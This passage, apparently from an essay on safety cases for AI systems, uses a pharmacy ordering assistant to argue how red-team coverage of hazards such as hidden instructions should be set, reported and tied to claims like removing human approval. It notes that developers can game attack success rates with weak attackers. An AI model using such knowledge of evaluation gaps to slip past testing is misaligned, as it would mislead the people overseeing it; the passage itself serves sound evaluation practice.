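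A required percentage would also put developers who look harder for hazards at a disadvantage. The pharmacy's original campaign covers all ten listed hazards, or 100%. If the developers discover two more, duplicate refills and hidden instructions, and add them to the list, coverage drops to 83% until they write new tests. A competitor that never looked would still report 100%. Similarly, adding a checking method to Huang's ledger never increases the number of unaddressed requirements while the list stays fixed, but discovering a requirement can.

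This is a strong argument against a pass mark, but a weaker one against reporting coverage. A safety case could give the list of hazards, its history and the number of valid attempts for each entry, without reducing them to one percentage. A reviewer would see that the pharmacy's list had grown from 10 to 12 and could count that in its favour.

Removing coverage figures wouldn't stop gaming either. A developer who wants a low attack success rate can choose a weak attacker, and a reader who sees only "no failures found" can't tell whether the attacker was weak.

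### A requirement tied to the credit claimed

The arguments support making the requirement depend on how a developer uses the result. If the pharmacy runs a campaign only to find and fix flaws, it doesn't need coverage criteria. It can let the red team follow its instincts and change direction whenever something looks promising.

If the pharmacy's safety case cites a clean result, the pharmacy should have set the hazard list and the minimum effort before the campaign began. It should then report what the campaign covered, how many independently planted flaws the campaign found, and what remains untested. A random sample of real use could replace the hazard list for claims about everyday failures, but not for claims about attacks.

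The standard should be higher if the pharmacy chain uses the clean result to justify dropping another safeguard. DO-178C moves a tool from criterion 3 to criterion 2 for the same reason. The chain might cancel the pharmacists' week of testing or, more seriously, let the assistant place orders without human approval. Even a good detection rate might not be enough to justify removing human approval, and the chain could keep that step for controlled drugs and children's medicines.

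The pharmacy's safety case might then include the following entry. Two groups wrote the hazard list separately, and a trial with customers added one more hazard. The red team made at least 50 valid attempts for every pair of hazard and technique, and found 16 of 20 planted flaws. It tested eight languages but no spoken requests, so the chain has switched off speech input until someone tests it. An outside pharmacist who reads the entry can see that nobody tried an order from a carer who collects medicines for two people, and can ask for that test before the launch.
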